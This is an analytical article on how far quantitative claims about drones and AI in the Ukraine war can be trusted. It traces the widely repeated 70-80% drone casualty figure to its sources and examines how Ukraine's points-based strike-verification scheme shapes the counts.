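# How reliable are quantitative claims about AI's battlefield impact?

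## The kinds of figure and what they count

Armies, defence ministries, companies and journalists regularly publish figures on the effects of drones and artificial intelligence (AI) in war, such as how many soldiers drones kill, how often drones hit their targets, and how many targets an army strikes in a day. Most recent figures come from two wars, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, and the US campaign against Iran in 2026. In Ukraine, both armies rely heavily on small attack drones, and since about 2023 both have been adding software that does part of the pilot's work.

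Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced on 27 October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Monthly counts from the ministry's own news agency range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March and add up to 301,740, which rounds to the announced figure (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). A reader still has to find out who counted, what they counted, what larger total the figure is part of, and what role AI played.

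The ministry says that drone units film each strike and that officials check the film, but it is less clear what they count. Rushton's headline uses "killed or wounded", his first paragraph "killed or severely wounded", and a later one "killed or irrecoverably wounded", while ArmyInform uses "casualties". A soldier with a shrapnel cut who is back in his trench within a fortnight would fit only some of these descriptions.

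The total is even harder to establish. For September, Rushton divides the ministry's 32,739 drone casualties by 46,230 Russian losses from all weapons, a figure from Ukraine's General Staff (the army's high command), and gets about 70%. The same calculation gives an implausible result for January to May. *Russia suffers over 300,000 military losses in Ukraine since start of 2026* (Taradiuk, 2026) reports that the General Staff counted 301,030 Russians killed and wounded from January to 15 September, including 124,170 in the three summer months and 20,360 in September, which leaves 156,500 for January to May. ArmyInform's drone counts for those five months total 154,274, or nearly 99%, compared with 70% for the summer. If both series are right, casualties from all other weapons combined rose from about 450 a month before June to more than 12,000 a month over the summer. Heavier summer fighting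 would explain some increase, but hardly one that large. More likely, the two offices do not count the same people in the same way.

As for AI, nothing in ArmyInform's report of the announcement concerns it.

Forecasters use such numbers anyway because they have little direct evidence of how fast armies will adopt military AI, how much advantage it will give, or whether it will shorten wars. A casualty share that rises from year to year looks like an adoption curve, and a kill ratio looks like a measure of advantage. The numbers also come out monthly and are easy to put in a spreadsheet.

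### The basic terms

A casualty is a soldier or civilian killed or wounded. Readers often take the word to mean deaths, and the size of that mistake depends on the period and the source. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put Russian casualties at 1.4 million by July 2026, of whom 400,000 to 450,000, or roughly three in ten, had died. Ukrainian commanders say that up to 70% of recent Russian casualties die, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. Some sources also count the missing and the captured, and the missing alone can double a total. By late October 2026, the volunteer project UALosses had the names of 106,285 Ukrainian soldiers killed and another 105,786 missing.

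An irrecoverable loss is a soldier killed or hurt too badly to return to service. Soviet military statistics also counted the missing and the captured, and present-day sources vary in whom they include. These losses are hard to count from drone video, which may show a soldier fall but not whether he recovers enough to return to service.

The remaining terms are fractions, so each depends on what is counted in its numerator and denominator. Casualty share is the percentage of all casualties attributed to one kind of weapon. Kill ratio is one side's losses divided by the other's. Hit rate is the share of launched drones that strike their target.

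In a hypothetical battle, a force attacks a defended village and fails. The defenders use drones, artillery, mines and rifles, and afterwards someone with perfect knowledge records what each weapon did to the attackers.

| What the observer counts | All weapons | Drones | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes that hit something | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Soldiers killed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Soldiers killed or too badly hurt to return | 80 | 44 | 55% |
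| All soldiers killed and wounded | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Vehicles destroyed | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Every row in the table is true. Drones make nearly all the strikes because each drone is a separate small attack, often on an antenna or an empty dugout, while one shell that lands among a group of men wounds several. Mines stop many of the vehicles. A drone force spokesman would quote the 90% figure, while an artillery officer could cite the 40% figure.

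The kill ratio changes just as easily with what is counted. If the defenders lose 10 killed and 70 wounded, the ratio is 5 to 1 in their favour for deaths and 2 to 1 for casualties. Carelessly comparing the attackers' casualties with the defenders' deaths gives 16 to 1. If the defenders launched 600 drones to get their 180 hits, the hit rate is 30%. It rises to 40% if the 150 drones that crashed or lost their signal on the way are left out, and to 80% if only the 225 that began a final dive are counted.

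The same is true of real figures. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made more than 95% of strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). This is consistent with a 70% share of casualties in the same month, because most strikes do not hit people. By 19 November the Defence Ministry had counted more than 2 million targets hit by drones, according to h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026). About 320,000 of these, roughly one in six, were soldiers killed or severely wounded. The rest included vehicles, command posts, radio equipment and other drones. Hits on Russian drones alone had reached 408,000 by late October, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026).

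The ministry also said that crews logged 1.8 million completed missions in September. Verified hits reached a record of just over 257,000 in October, about 14% of September's missions. That percentage is not a hit rate, because a drone mission may be a reconnaissance flight or a supply run.

### Where the AI is

Most attack drones over Ukraine have been first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through the drone's camera. Their weak point is the radio link, which jamming can cut. A drone that loses its pilot a few hundred metres short of the target usually misses.

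Terminal guidance is a remedy for this. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the screen, then the software stores the image and steers the rest of the way, with or without a signal. Claims that AI raises hit rates mostly concern this software. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), stressed that these drones could not tell targets apart by themselves, so a person still had to choose. They also made mistakes. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

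Target recognition software, trained on many images, marks what looks like a tank or a soldier in a video feed. It can run far from the drone. Ukrainian staff watch video streams through a system called Vezha, where software named Avengers flags possible targets for them to pass to strike units. It can also run on board, in which case the drone may not need a pilot. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, flying in groups of two to six, that reportedly chose its own targets and struck without anyone's approval. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in May 2025, as a trial.

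Decision-support systems sort intelligence and propose or rank targets for human commanders. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, merges satellite images, radar tracks and social media posts, and other software then searches the merged data for vehicles and buildings. These systems are expected to speed up targeting, so claims about them, including those from the Iran campaign, tend to be about the number of targets struck per day.

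The military systems called "AI" differ from one another and fail in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people writing about these systems avoid the word as far as they can and name the system instead. This is sound advice for anyone reading statistics, because evidence that terminal guidance helps an FPV drone hit a truck doesn't show whether ranking software picks the right building.

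A drone figure is therefore not an AI figure either. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. AI now helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, though it cannot yet fully replace the operator, according to *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), a September report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. A month later Kakissis, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reported that both armies used AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. The part of the 302,000 that involved some AI is therefore probably larger than it would have been in 2025, but the ministry's monthly counts do not separate it out.

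Much of the recent change in drones has nothing to do with AI. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable back to the pilot, which leaves no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026). A cable solves the same problem as terminal guidance, and more simply. (The coincidence of numbers is unlucky. In the autumn of 2026 a reader could meet 70% as the share of Russian casualties that drones cause, as the share of Russian casualties who die, and as the share of one force's drones that fly on a wire.)

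The drone total also omits some casualties in which AI played a part. A soldier spotted by Avengers is counted in the 302,000 if a pilot then kills him with a hand-flown drone, but not if a howitzer kills him, although AI played the same part in both cases. The total is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the casualties AI contributed to.

### Who produces the numbers

General staffs benefit from reporting low losses of their own and high enemy losses, which encourage soldiers, voters and the allies who send weapons. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 26, 2026* (2026) gave the General Staff's running estimate as 1,645,899 "personnel", without separating killed from wounded. Kyiv had acknowledged 55,000 of its own soldiers killed by early February 2026, when the BBC's estimate was 200,000. Moscow claims to have killed or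 wounded 1.5 million Ukrainians, but it last gave a number for its own dead in September 2022, as Радіо Свобода noted in *Генштаб ЗСУ оновив дані про втрати РФ*.

Defence ministries also have programmes to defend. Brave1, the Ukrainian state technology cluster that checks the strike videos, develops drones as well. Combat units gain from verified hits, which earn them points that they exchange for drones and other equipment. But a ministry that rewards hits with equipment loses some to every false claim it accepts, so it has reason to be strict. The counts can also be too low. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that his pilots inflict more losses than the published figure shows because they count only verified ones, as Mukhina reported in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (2026).

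Companies have the clearest motive to exaggerate, since a high hit rate helps them sell drones. Wood and colleagues add that journalists writing about Palantir often seem to echo its marketing without scrutiny. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on frontline drones. This account deserves more weight than marketing claims because it goes against the manufacturer's commercial interest.

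United Nations monitors and volunteer counters tend to undercount, because their credibility depends on never listing someone who turns out to be alive. The UN had confirmed 17,994 civilians killed in Ukraine by the end of October 2026 and considers the true number much higher. BBC News Russian and the Russian outlet Mediazona collect names from obituaries, cemeteries and memorials, and had listed 289,136 Russian dead by mid-November. Experts the BBC consulted think this method finds 45% to 65% of the real toll.

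Think tanks such as CSIS mostly build estimates from other people's data. Striking numbers bring them attention, but they lose credibility if the numbers are wrong, and it is hard to say in general which matters more. Intelligence services have intercepts and satellite pictures that nobody else has, but they publish round totals without showing how they calculated them, and their governments decide when to release them. Western services have also been reluctant to publish their estimates of Ukraine's losses, for fear of undermining an ally. Britain's estimate of Russian casualties stood at 1.5 million on 11 September 2026. Two days earlier, the Ukrainian General Staff had announced 1,500,870, and an outsider cannot tell whether Britain had confirmed Ukraine's number or borrowed it.

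## Tracing a figure to its first source

The doubt over whether Britain counted Russian casualties itself or borrowed Ukraine's total also applies to the best-known statistic of the drone war, that drones cause 70 to 80% of the casualties in Ukraine. Members of parliament, generals, journalists and an intelligence service have all given this figure or one close to it. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had counted separately, but if they all got the figure from the same few people, it is only as reliable as those people's information.

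In circular reporting, several publications seem to confirm one another but rest on the same original statement. It is hard to spot from any one publication, because each may be honest and cite a respectable source. The way to find it is to trace the statements back by date.

### The statements in order

The 80% figure had been published by late November 2024. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that drone units accounted for at least 80% of Russia's front-line losses, according to Ground News' summary, *Ukraine's drone units are inflicting 80% of the frontline casualties on Russia*.

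The version that later writers cite appeared on 3 March 2025 in the New York Times article *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky*, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament and a colonel in the country's Security Service, said that drones inflicted about 70% of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Unnamed commanders said that drones caused up to 80% of deaths and injuries in some battles. Neither Kostenko nor the commanders explained how they arrived at their figures.

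In about April 2025 Kostenko gave a different figure. According to *Kostenko*, an article by the state news agency Ukrinform, he said that drones had killed 65% of the Russian soldiers who died on the battlefield, citing "last year's statistics". On 15 April Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone brigade, told a military radio station that drones caused up to 65% of Russian losses, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Account for Up to 65% of Russian Casualties, Commander Says* (2025). RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units* reports that other Ukrainian commanders said drones caused up to 70% of Russian deaths and casualties.

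Outside Ukraine, publications began reporting the figure as a range. The trade publication Army Technology (2025) wrote in April that drones caused 70 to 80% of both sides' daily combat losses, citing only "current understanding". Unnamed Western officials gave the same range for both armies in the British newspaper The Sun, and Online.ua's *Not artillery. Experts named the "dominant killer" on the front* repeated it for Ukrainian readers. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until February 2024, wrote in a newspaper column that strike drones caused nearly 80% of losses of personnel and equipment, according to Espreso's *Strike drones cause nearly 80% of battlefield losses*.

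In *Game of drones* (2025), published in October 2025, the Warsaw think tank OSW attributed 70 to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published on 26 January 2026, Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, one of the country's intelligence services, attributed the same share of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones. By June Tom Cole, a US congressman from Oklahoma, had said that drones caused 70% of the casualties in the war. Oklahoma Watch, a local newsroom, checked his statement in *Have 70% of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war been caused by drones* (2026).

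| Date | Speaker | Share | What the speaker counted | Whose losses | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Kostenko | About 70% | Casualties | Both | None |
| 3 March 2025 | Unnamed commanders | Up to 80%, in some battles | Deaths and injuries | Not stated | None |
| About April 2025 | Kostenko | 65% | Deaths | Russian | "Last year's statistics" |
| 15 April 2025 | Fedorenko | Up to 65% | Losses | Russian | None |
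| April 2025 | Army Technology | 70–80% | Daily combat losses | Both | "Current understanding" |
| Undated | Unnamed Western officials | 70–80% | Losses | Both | Unspecified intelligence |
| Undated | Zaluzhnyi | Nearly 80% | Personnel and equipment together | Not stated | None |
| October 2025 | OSW | 70–80% | Killed and wounded | Russian | The New York Times article |
| January 2026 | Latvian bureau | 70–80% | Killed and wounded | Both | None |
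| By June 2026 | Cole | 70% | Casualties | Both | None |

### How many observations the chain contains

The table's ten rows represent far fewer counts. OSW's footnote for the range cites only the New York Times article, so its paper adds no evidence beyond what Kostenko and the commanders said. Army Technology and Cole were repeating what others had said. Only the Ukrainian officers and officials, the unnamed Western officials and the Latvian bureau might have had first-hand knowledge.

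The Ukrainians probably drew on the same records. Kostenko was the only person in the chain to mention a specific body of data, "last year's statistics", and he did not say who compiled it. Fedorenko gave the same 65%, also for Russian losses, at about the same time. Zaluzhnyi had left his command and must have relied on what others told him. His number cannot come from Kostenko's statistics, because Kostenko also put the drone share of destroyed equipment at 75%, and no average of 65% and 75% comes to nearly 80%. Zaluzhnyi either had newer data or was speaking loosely.

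People who read the same records will agree with one another even if the records are wrong. Semafor pointed to a likely error, since drones film their kills while analysts mostly cannot see the casualties that artillery causes. Fedorenko also has an interest in the answer. He said in the same interview that the army expands drone units that perform well, measured partly by the number of enemy units they destroy.

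Kostenko's claim about both armies could rest on two separate records, strike videos for the Russians and medical files for the Ukrainians, and a member of the defence committee might see both. But his two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose Russia suffers two casualties for every Ukrainian one, and drones cause the same share of deaths as of injuries. If drones cause 65% of Russian casualties and 70% of the combined total, they must cause 80% of Ukrainian ones. Russian forces would then rely on drones more heavily than Ukrainian forces do, even though Russia has the advantage in artillery. That is possible, but he was more likely rounding or thinking of different periods.

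The Western officials may have had their own intelligence, but their being Western does not prove it. On 3 April 2026, for example, President Zelenskyy announced that drones had caused 96% of Russia's confirmed losses in March, a figure from Ukraine's own tally (Euromaidan Press, *Drones caused 96% of Russia's losses in March*). Twelve days later John Healey, the British defence secretary, gave the same figure while announcing a package of weapons for Ukraine (Euromaidan Press, *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones*, 2026). A reader who saw only Healey's statement could easily have taken it for a British finding.

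The Latvian report is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell whether the bureau checked the figure against its own material before publishing it. The report uses the phrase "our information indicates" for some claims, such as Russia's readiness to go on fighting through 2026. The sentence on drone casualties has no such phrase and no reference, and the range it gives had already been circulating for at least nine months.

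So the chain contains one identifiable original source, the Ukrainian military's own records, and perhaps two more that cannot be confirmed. A cautious count of original sources is therefore closer to one than to three.

### The case that different observers agree

Other sources still support a respectable argument that the figure is roughly right, and the best of these are doctors. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed data from an unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine under heavy Russian attack. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, said that according to the data, FPV drone attacks along highways caused 70% of the injuries among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. A hospital records a wound whether or not anyone filmed the strike, and its staff gain nothing from crediting drones over shells. They also see Ukrainian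 casualties, which Ukraine's strike videos do not cover.

The evidence is thin, though. It is second-hand and comes from one place, where Russian drones were hunting vehicles on the supply roads. It counts soldiers and civilians together and leaves out everyone who died before reaching a doctor.

Rob Lee, an American analyst and former Marine who has spent long periods at the front, discussed on the podcast ChinaTalk why drones cause 80% of casualties. He has better access than most commentators, but visitors to the front learn much of what they know from the soldiers who host them. Kostenko's claim is also somewhat more credible because he included Ukraine's own losses, and an official gains little by admitting that Russian drones cause most of them.

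These witnesses would probably have noticed if drones caused only a fifth of casualties, but they would not have noticed the difference between 60% and 80%. Their agreement therefore supports the weaker claim that drones now kill more soldiers than all the older weapons together, which requires only a share above one half. Ukrainian commanders and officials also made this claim in the New York Times article.

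The numbers are close enough to raise some suspicion. Deaths, casualties and lost equipment should give different shares, as they did in the hypothetical village battle. Yet the speakers in the chain were counting different things, and nearly all of them gave figures between 65% and 80%. One explanation is that people remember a number around three-quarters and attach it to whatever they are discussing.

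This matters most to anyone who wants a trend. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and around 80% in 2025. The direction is surely right, but the trend after 2023 is unclear. In order of publication, the figures are at least 80% (November 2024), about 70% (March 2025), 65% for the year 2024 (April 2025), 70 to 80% (January 2026) and 96% for March 2026. The differences between speakers' figures are as large as any change a forecaster would be trying to measure.

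### What happens to a figure in repetition

Qualifiers are easily lost when a figure is repeated. In the New York Times, "up to 80%" was the highest value commanders had seen in some battles, and "about 70%" applied to both armies. OSW combined the two into a range of 70 to 80% and applied it to Russian casualties along the whole front. The Business Insider summary gives both "at least 80%" of front-line losses and "80% of Russian losses" within a few lines.

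Rounding also distorts figures. Politico's headline on the Latvian report replaced a range with its midpoint, 3 out of 4, and AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reproduced that headline. Online.ua gave only the upper end of the range, 8 out of 10. In May 2026, an American radio host introducing Price's *Drones are changing the face of warfare, including battlefield medicine* (2026) said "by some estimates, more than 80%" without naming a source. The Kyiv Independent stated around 80% as fact.

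In one case, a lost qualifier helped support a claim about AI. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* gave the share as over 70%, then argued that adding AI would make drone warfare far worse. Hand-flown drones caused most of those losses, so the figure is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true. Zaluzhnyi made a similar jump in his column, from the share of losses that drones cause to the speed and accuracy of AI-powered machines.

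Sometimes the thing counted changes while the number stays the same. In April 2025, Kostenko was quoted talking about soldiers killed. Odessa Journal's *Roman Kostenko* kept the quotation but put "65% of Russian casualties" in the headline, adding the wounded, whom his figure did not cover.

The third kind of distortion comes from multiplying one estimate by another. Army Technology took Ukraine's claim to have inflicted about 1,300 casualties on Russian forces in the 24 hours to 8 April 2025, applied its own estimate that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties, and concluded that drones had probably caused more than 1,000 of them. That range gives 910 to 1,040, and the total passes 1,000 only if the share is about 77% or more. Fedorenko's estimate of 65%, from the same month, would give 845.

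The 1,300 is also uncertain. If Ukraine had overstated Russian losses by 30%, the true total would be 1,000, and 65% of that would be 650. The published result is more than 50% higher, although neither input looks wildly wrong by itself. Readers also can't tell from the result alone that it was calculated by multiplication. Someone who later finds "more than 1,000 drone casualties" in one article and "1,300 casualties" in another can divide them, get 77%, and believe that the 70 to 80% range has been confirmed.

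### The fact check and the UN figure

In its fact check of 9 June 2026, Oklahoma Watch told readers that the 70% figure came mainly from Ukrainian officials and not from verified data, which few of the other publications had done. But it went wrong when it looked for verified data. It reported that, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), short-range drones had caused 70% of Ukrainian civilian casualties in January 2025.

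The mission's update for that month, *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (HRMMU, 2025), gives 70% only for the government-controlled parts of Kherson region, where Russian drone crews operate close to a populated city. Nationwide, it lists 139 civilians killed and 738 injured. Short-range drones killed 38 of these people and injured 223, which is 261 of 877 casualties, or just under 30%. If the fact check's 70% applied nationwide, these drones would have caused about 614 casualties.

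The correct national figure was easy to find at the time. UN News' *Short-range drones* (2025) gave almost 30%, and Ukrinform's *In January, drones cause more civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) gave 27% of deaths and 30% of injuries. The mistake most likely came from the layout of the UN summary. One sentence ranks short-range drones as the deadliest weapon in the country, and the next gives the 70% for Kherson, so anyone who skips the opening words of the second sentence will read the figure as national. Euromaidan Press' *I had no time to hide* (2025) misread the same line differently, giving 70% as Kherson region's share of the casualties along the Dnipro River rather than the share of Kherson's casualties caused by drones.

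The correction does not refute Cole, because drones can cause a low share of civilian casualties and a high share of military ones. Civilians far from the front die mostly from larger weapons, and a single attack can shift the monthly shares considerably. Two aerial bombs on Zaporizhzhia on 8 January accounted for 129 of the month's 877 casualties. But the fact check cited the UN figure as evidence that drones are a dominant cause of casualties, and 30% supports that much less than 70% would. The other sources it lists do not make up for the weaker support, since some cover battlefield hits, some military casualties and some civilian casualties. They include the Politico story on the Latvian report.

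### A procedure for tracing a figure

The steps below take an hour or two for a well-known figure, and less for one that appears in few places.

1. Write down the claim with its number, what it counts, whose losses, which period and which area. Leave a blank where the writer gave nothing, and do not fill it from memory.
2. Follow the citation to the earlier publication, and repeat until you reach a named person, a dataset or a dead end. Then search for older uses of the same number, since the best-known statement is often not the first.
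3. Compare the wording at each step with the wording before it. Where they differ, use the earlier one, unless the later writer has added new evidence.
4. If the number is a product of other numbers, trace each of them separately.
5. Ask what record the original speaker could have seen, such as strike videos, hospital files, intercepts or his own unit's reports, and whether he would gain from a high or a low figure.
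6. Group the statements by the record behind them, whoever published them. Put those with no known basis in a group of their own, and treat them as possible repeats.
7. Look for someone with a different kind of record who would have noticed a large error. Note how large the error would have to be before that person noticed it.

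## Checking how strikes and kills were counted

Most of the Ukrainian drone figures are based on videos that military units film of their own strikes and upload to Delta, the armed forces' battlefield management system. Analysts at Brave1, the state technology cluster, check the claims, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. This scheme, officially the Army of Drones Bonus and usually called ePoints, began as a trial in August 2024. By April 2026, about 95% of Ukraine's drone units were using it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

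Each step can introduce errors. Some make the count too high and others make it too low.

### Filming the strike

A claim needs at least two videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One usually comes from the attacking drone and the other from a surveillance drone overhead. In one brigade's pair from April 2026, the first video shows a Russian soldier throwing his hands above his head and running before the picture cuts out. The second shows him lying motionless in the field. The Post could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

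The two-video rule excludes many real hits. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a drone pilot from the 152nd Jaeger Brigade explained that the attacking drone's feed may cut out just before impact, or the surveillance drone may be busy directing artillery. A pilot from another regiment said that his crews flew 10 to 15 km behind Russian lines on missions that did not count because nobody could film the result. The missing footage makes the count too low, especially for deep strikes.

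Strikes by other weapons produce even less footage. *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, credited drones with 33,988 of the Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026 and artillery with 1,363. Kabachynskyi (2026), writing for the government-run UNITED24 Media, acknowledged that officials cannot identify the result of every artillery strike or always verify casualties from small arms. The count is therefore too low for artillery and small arms, and any drone share computed from it is too high.

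Film is also poor evidence of how badly a soldier is hurt. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch, reported a record 801 Russian soldiers hit on 8 November 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Hitting 801 Russian Troops* (2026), 281 of them were dead and 520 wounded, so counting every hit as a kill would overstate the deaths almost threefold. The split between dead and wounded is uncertain, because a man lying still may be alive and a man who crawls away may bleed to death. If up to 70% of recent Russian casualties die, as Ukrainian commanders say, and the day was typical, up to about half of the 520 wounded would have died later.

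The ministry's monthly totals do not make this split. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the Post that it was unclear whether some of the wounded eventually return to the battlefield. The ministry's March announcement is also inconsistent, starting with soldiers "killed or seriously wounded" and ending with progress towards a goal of 50,000 "killed" per month.

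### Uploading the claim to Delta

Several units often fire at the same target, and each may claim it. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, published in July 2025, a Ukrainian soldier called Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that someone else had already disabled. People could be counted twice too. If one crew wounds a soldier and another kills him an hour later, both have film of a real hit, and he is counted as two casualties unless an analyst matches the place and time.

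Not every unit competes this way. Yuriy Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone brigade, told Shevko about two commanders who each insisted the other take credit for a contested vehicle. Fedorenko considered selfish commanders a minority.

The person on film may also not be a soldier. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, investigated footage that Russian military channels had celebrated as the "elimination" of enemy forces. Independent monitors realised that it showed a drone attacking a young civilian. The video never went through Delta, but Ukrainian analysts must also judge from a few seconds of film whom a drone has hit. Mistaking a civilian for a soldier raises the military count.

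The best-known allegation of outright forgery is false. A video circulating on Russian Telegram channels claimed that Ukrainian soldiers uploaded old or AI-generated strike footage, some bought from a site called StrikeVidMarket. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* traced the story to a channel impersonating a Ukrainian brigade and found no active StrikeVidMarket website. A detection service estimated a 99.3% probability that the narrator's voice was AI-generated. The claim should therefore carry no weight, but disproving it does not show how many bad uploads get past the analysts.

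### Verification by Brave1

Some of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that they went through thousands of hits a day and sorted them as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Shevko wrote that the teams came from the Digital Ministry and the State Special Communications Service, a separate government agency.

The workload of the analysts who verify hits has grown quickly. Verified hits on targets of all kinds rose from 151,207 in March 2026 to just over 257,000 in October, or from about 4,900 a day to 8,300. Unless the staff grew as fast, each claim now gets less attention. A hurried analyst may reject good claims or accept bad ones, so it isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the count.

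The ministry's announcements for March and October give only the hits that the analysts accepted. A rejection rate would help somewhat, but if Brave1 rejected 20% of claims, for example, that could mean strict analysts or careless units. A better test would be to have outsiders score a random sample of accepted and rejected claims without knowing the original verdicts, which the stored videos make possible. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that his force's results can be checked in Delta, according to h.ua, but Delta is a military system that the public can't access.

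The lack of an outside check matters because Brave1 has an interest in the count. It created the competition and runs the online market where units spend their points. Andrii Hrytseniuk, its chief executive, told the Post that the "philosophy" was simple: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." A high count makes his programme look successful and brings the ministry closer to its monthly goal. But Brave1 also has reasons to reject false claims, which use up state equipment and would mislead the officials who use the record to decide what to buy. Without an audit, nobody can say which motive is stronger.

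### The points

The point value of each type of target is classified, the Post reported in May 2026, so outsiders know the current rules only from officials' remarks and press reports. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, which relied on The Times, listed 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 8 for wounding one. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page.

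The rules change often. In April 2026 the ministry added points for snipers, mobile air defence crews and army aviation, and a multiplier for new ways of using drones (Tumanova, *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated*). The newest change, from 4 December 2026, gives short-range air defence units five times the usual points for hitting one of Russia's jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

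| Target | Points | Date of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 12 | 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer, NDTV |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 2026 | NDTV |
| Soldier captured | Ten times a kill | Autumn 2025 | Digital State UA |
| Drone pilot | Twice an infantryman | May 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 | July 2025 | BBC |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | July 2025 | BBC |
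| Jet-powered attack drone | Five times a propeller-driven one | December 2026 | Laichter |

The gap between 8 and 12 points gives a crew a reason to strike a wounded man again, and to report a doubtful case as a death. The rewards are large. More than 400 units have used points to order equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year, according to Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн*. But Shevko found that in mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones through points, and some waited months for delivery.

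Changes to the point values have affected the count before. An infantryman was originally worth 2 points according to Brave1, or 3 according to Shevko. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and later became defence minister, said that raising the value from 2 points to 6 had doubled the number of "destroyed enemies" in one month (Euromaidan Press; *Politico*).

The government doubled the reward again in September 2025. The verified monthly count rose from about 18,000 killed or wounded that month to 35,000 in December. Some of the increase was surely real, because crews who had been chasing vehicles turned to infantry. Hrytseniuk attributed the change to Russia pulling its equipment back and sending small groups forward on foot. But higher points also reward crews for filming hits they would previously have left unrecorded.

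The number of units reporting may also have grown. Officials said in the Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* that 400 drone units were competing in September 2025, up from 95 in August. This seems to conflict with Shevko's article, which had already put the number above 420 in June. A real increase would raise the count even if no crew hit more people than before.

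The points scheme can also lower the infantry count by drawing crews away from soldiers in trenches. By June 2026 it was steering units towards harder targets such as barracks and trucks, according to Gazeta Digital's *Como funciona o sistema da Ucrânia que pontua soldados*, a summary of a Business Insider report.

### Is the count a minimum?

Supporters of the system can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that video is better evidence than a battalion headquarters' estimate, because other people can review it. Brovdi goes further and treats the verified count as a minimum.

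Whether he is right depends on two quantities. Let *c* be the share of real casualties that reach the verified record, and let *f* be the share of the record that is false or duplicated. If the record shows *R* casualties, the true number *T* is

T = R × (1 − f) / c

Brovdi argues that the record misses some real casualties, and it certainly does. But the true number is higher than the recorded one only if the missed casualties outnumber the false and duplicate entries. If a record of 2,699 casualties captures 70% of the real ones and 10% of its entries are wrong, the true number is 3,470. If it captures 95% and 15% of its entries are wrong, the true number is 2,415. These percentages are hypothetical, but no published data would rule out either pair.

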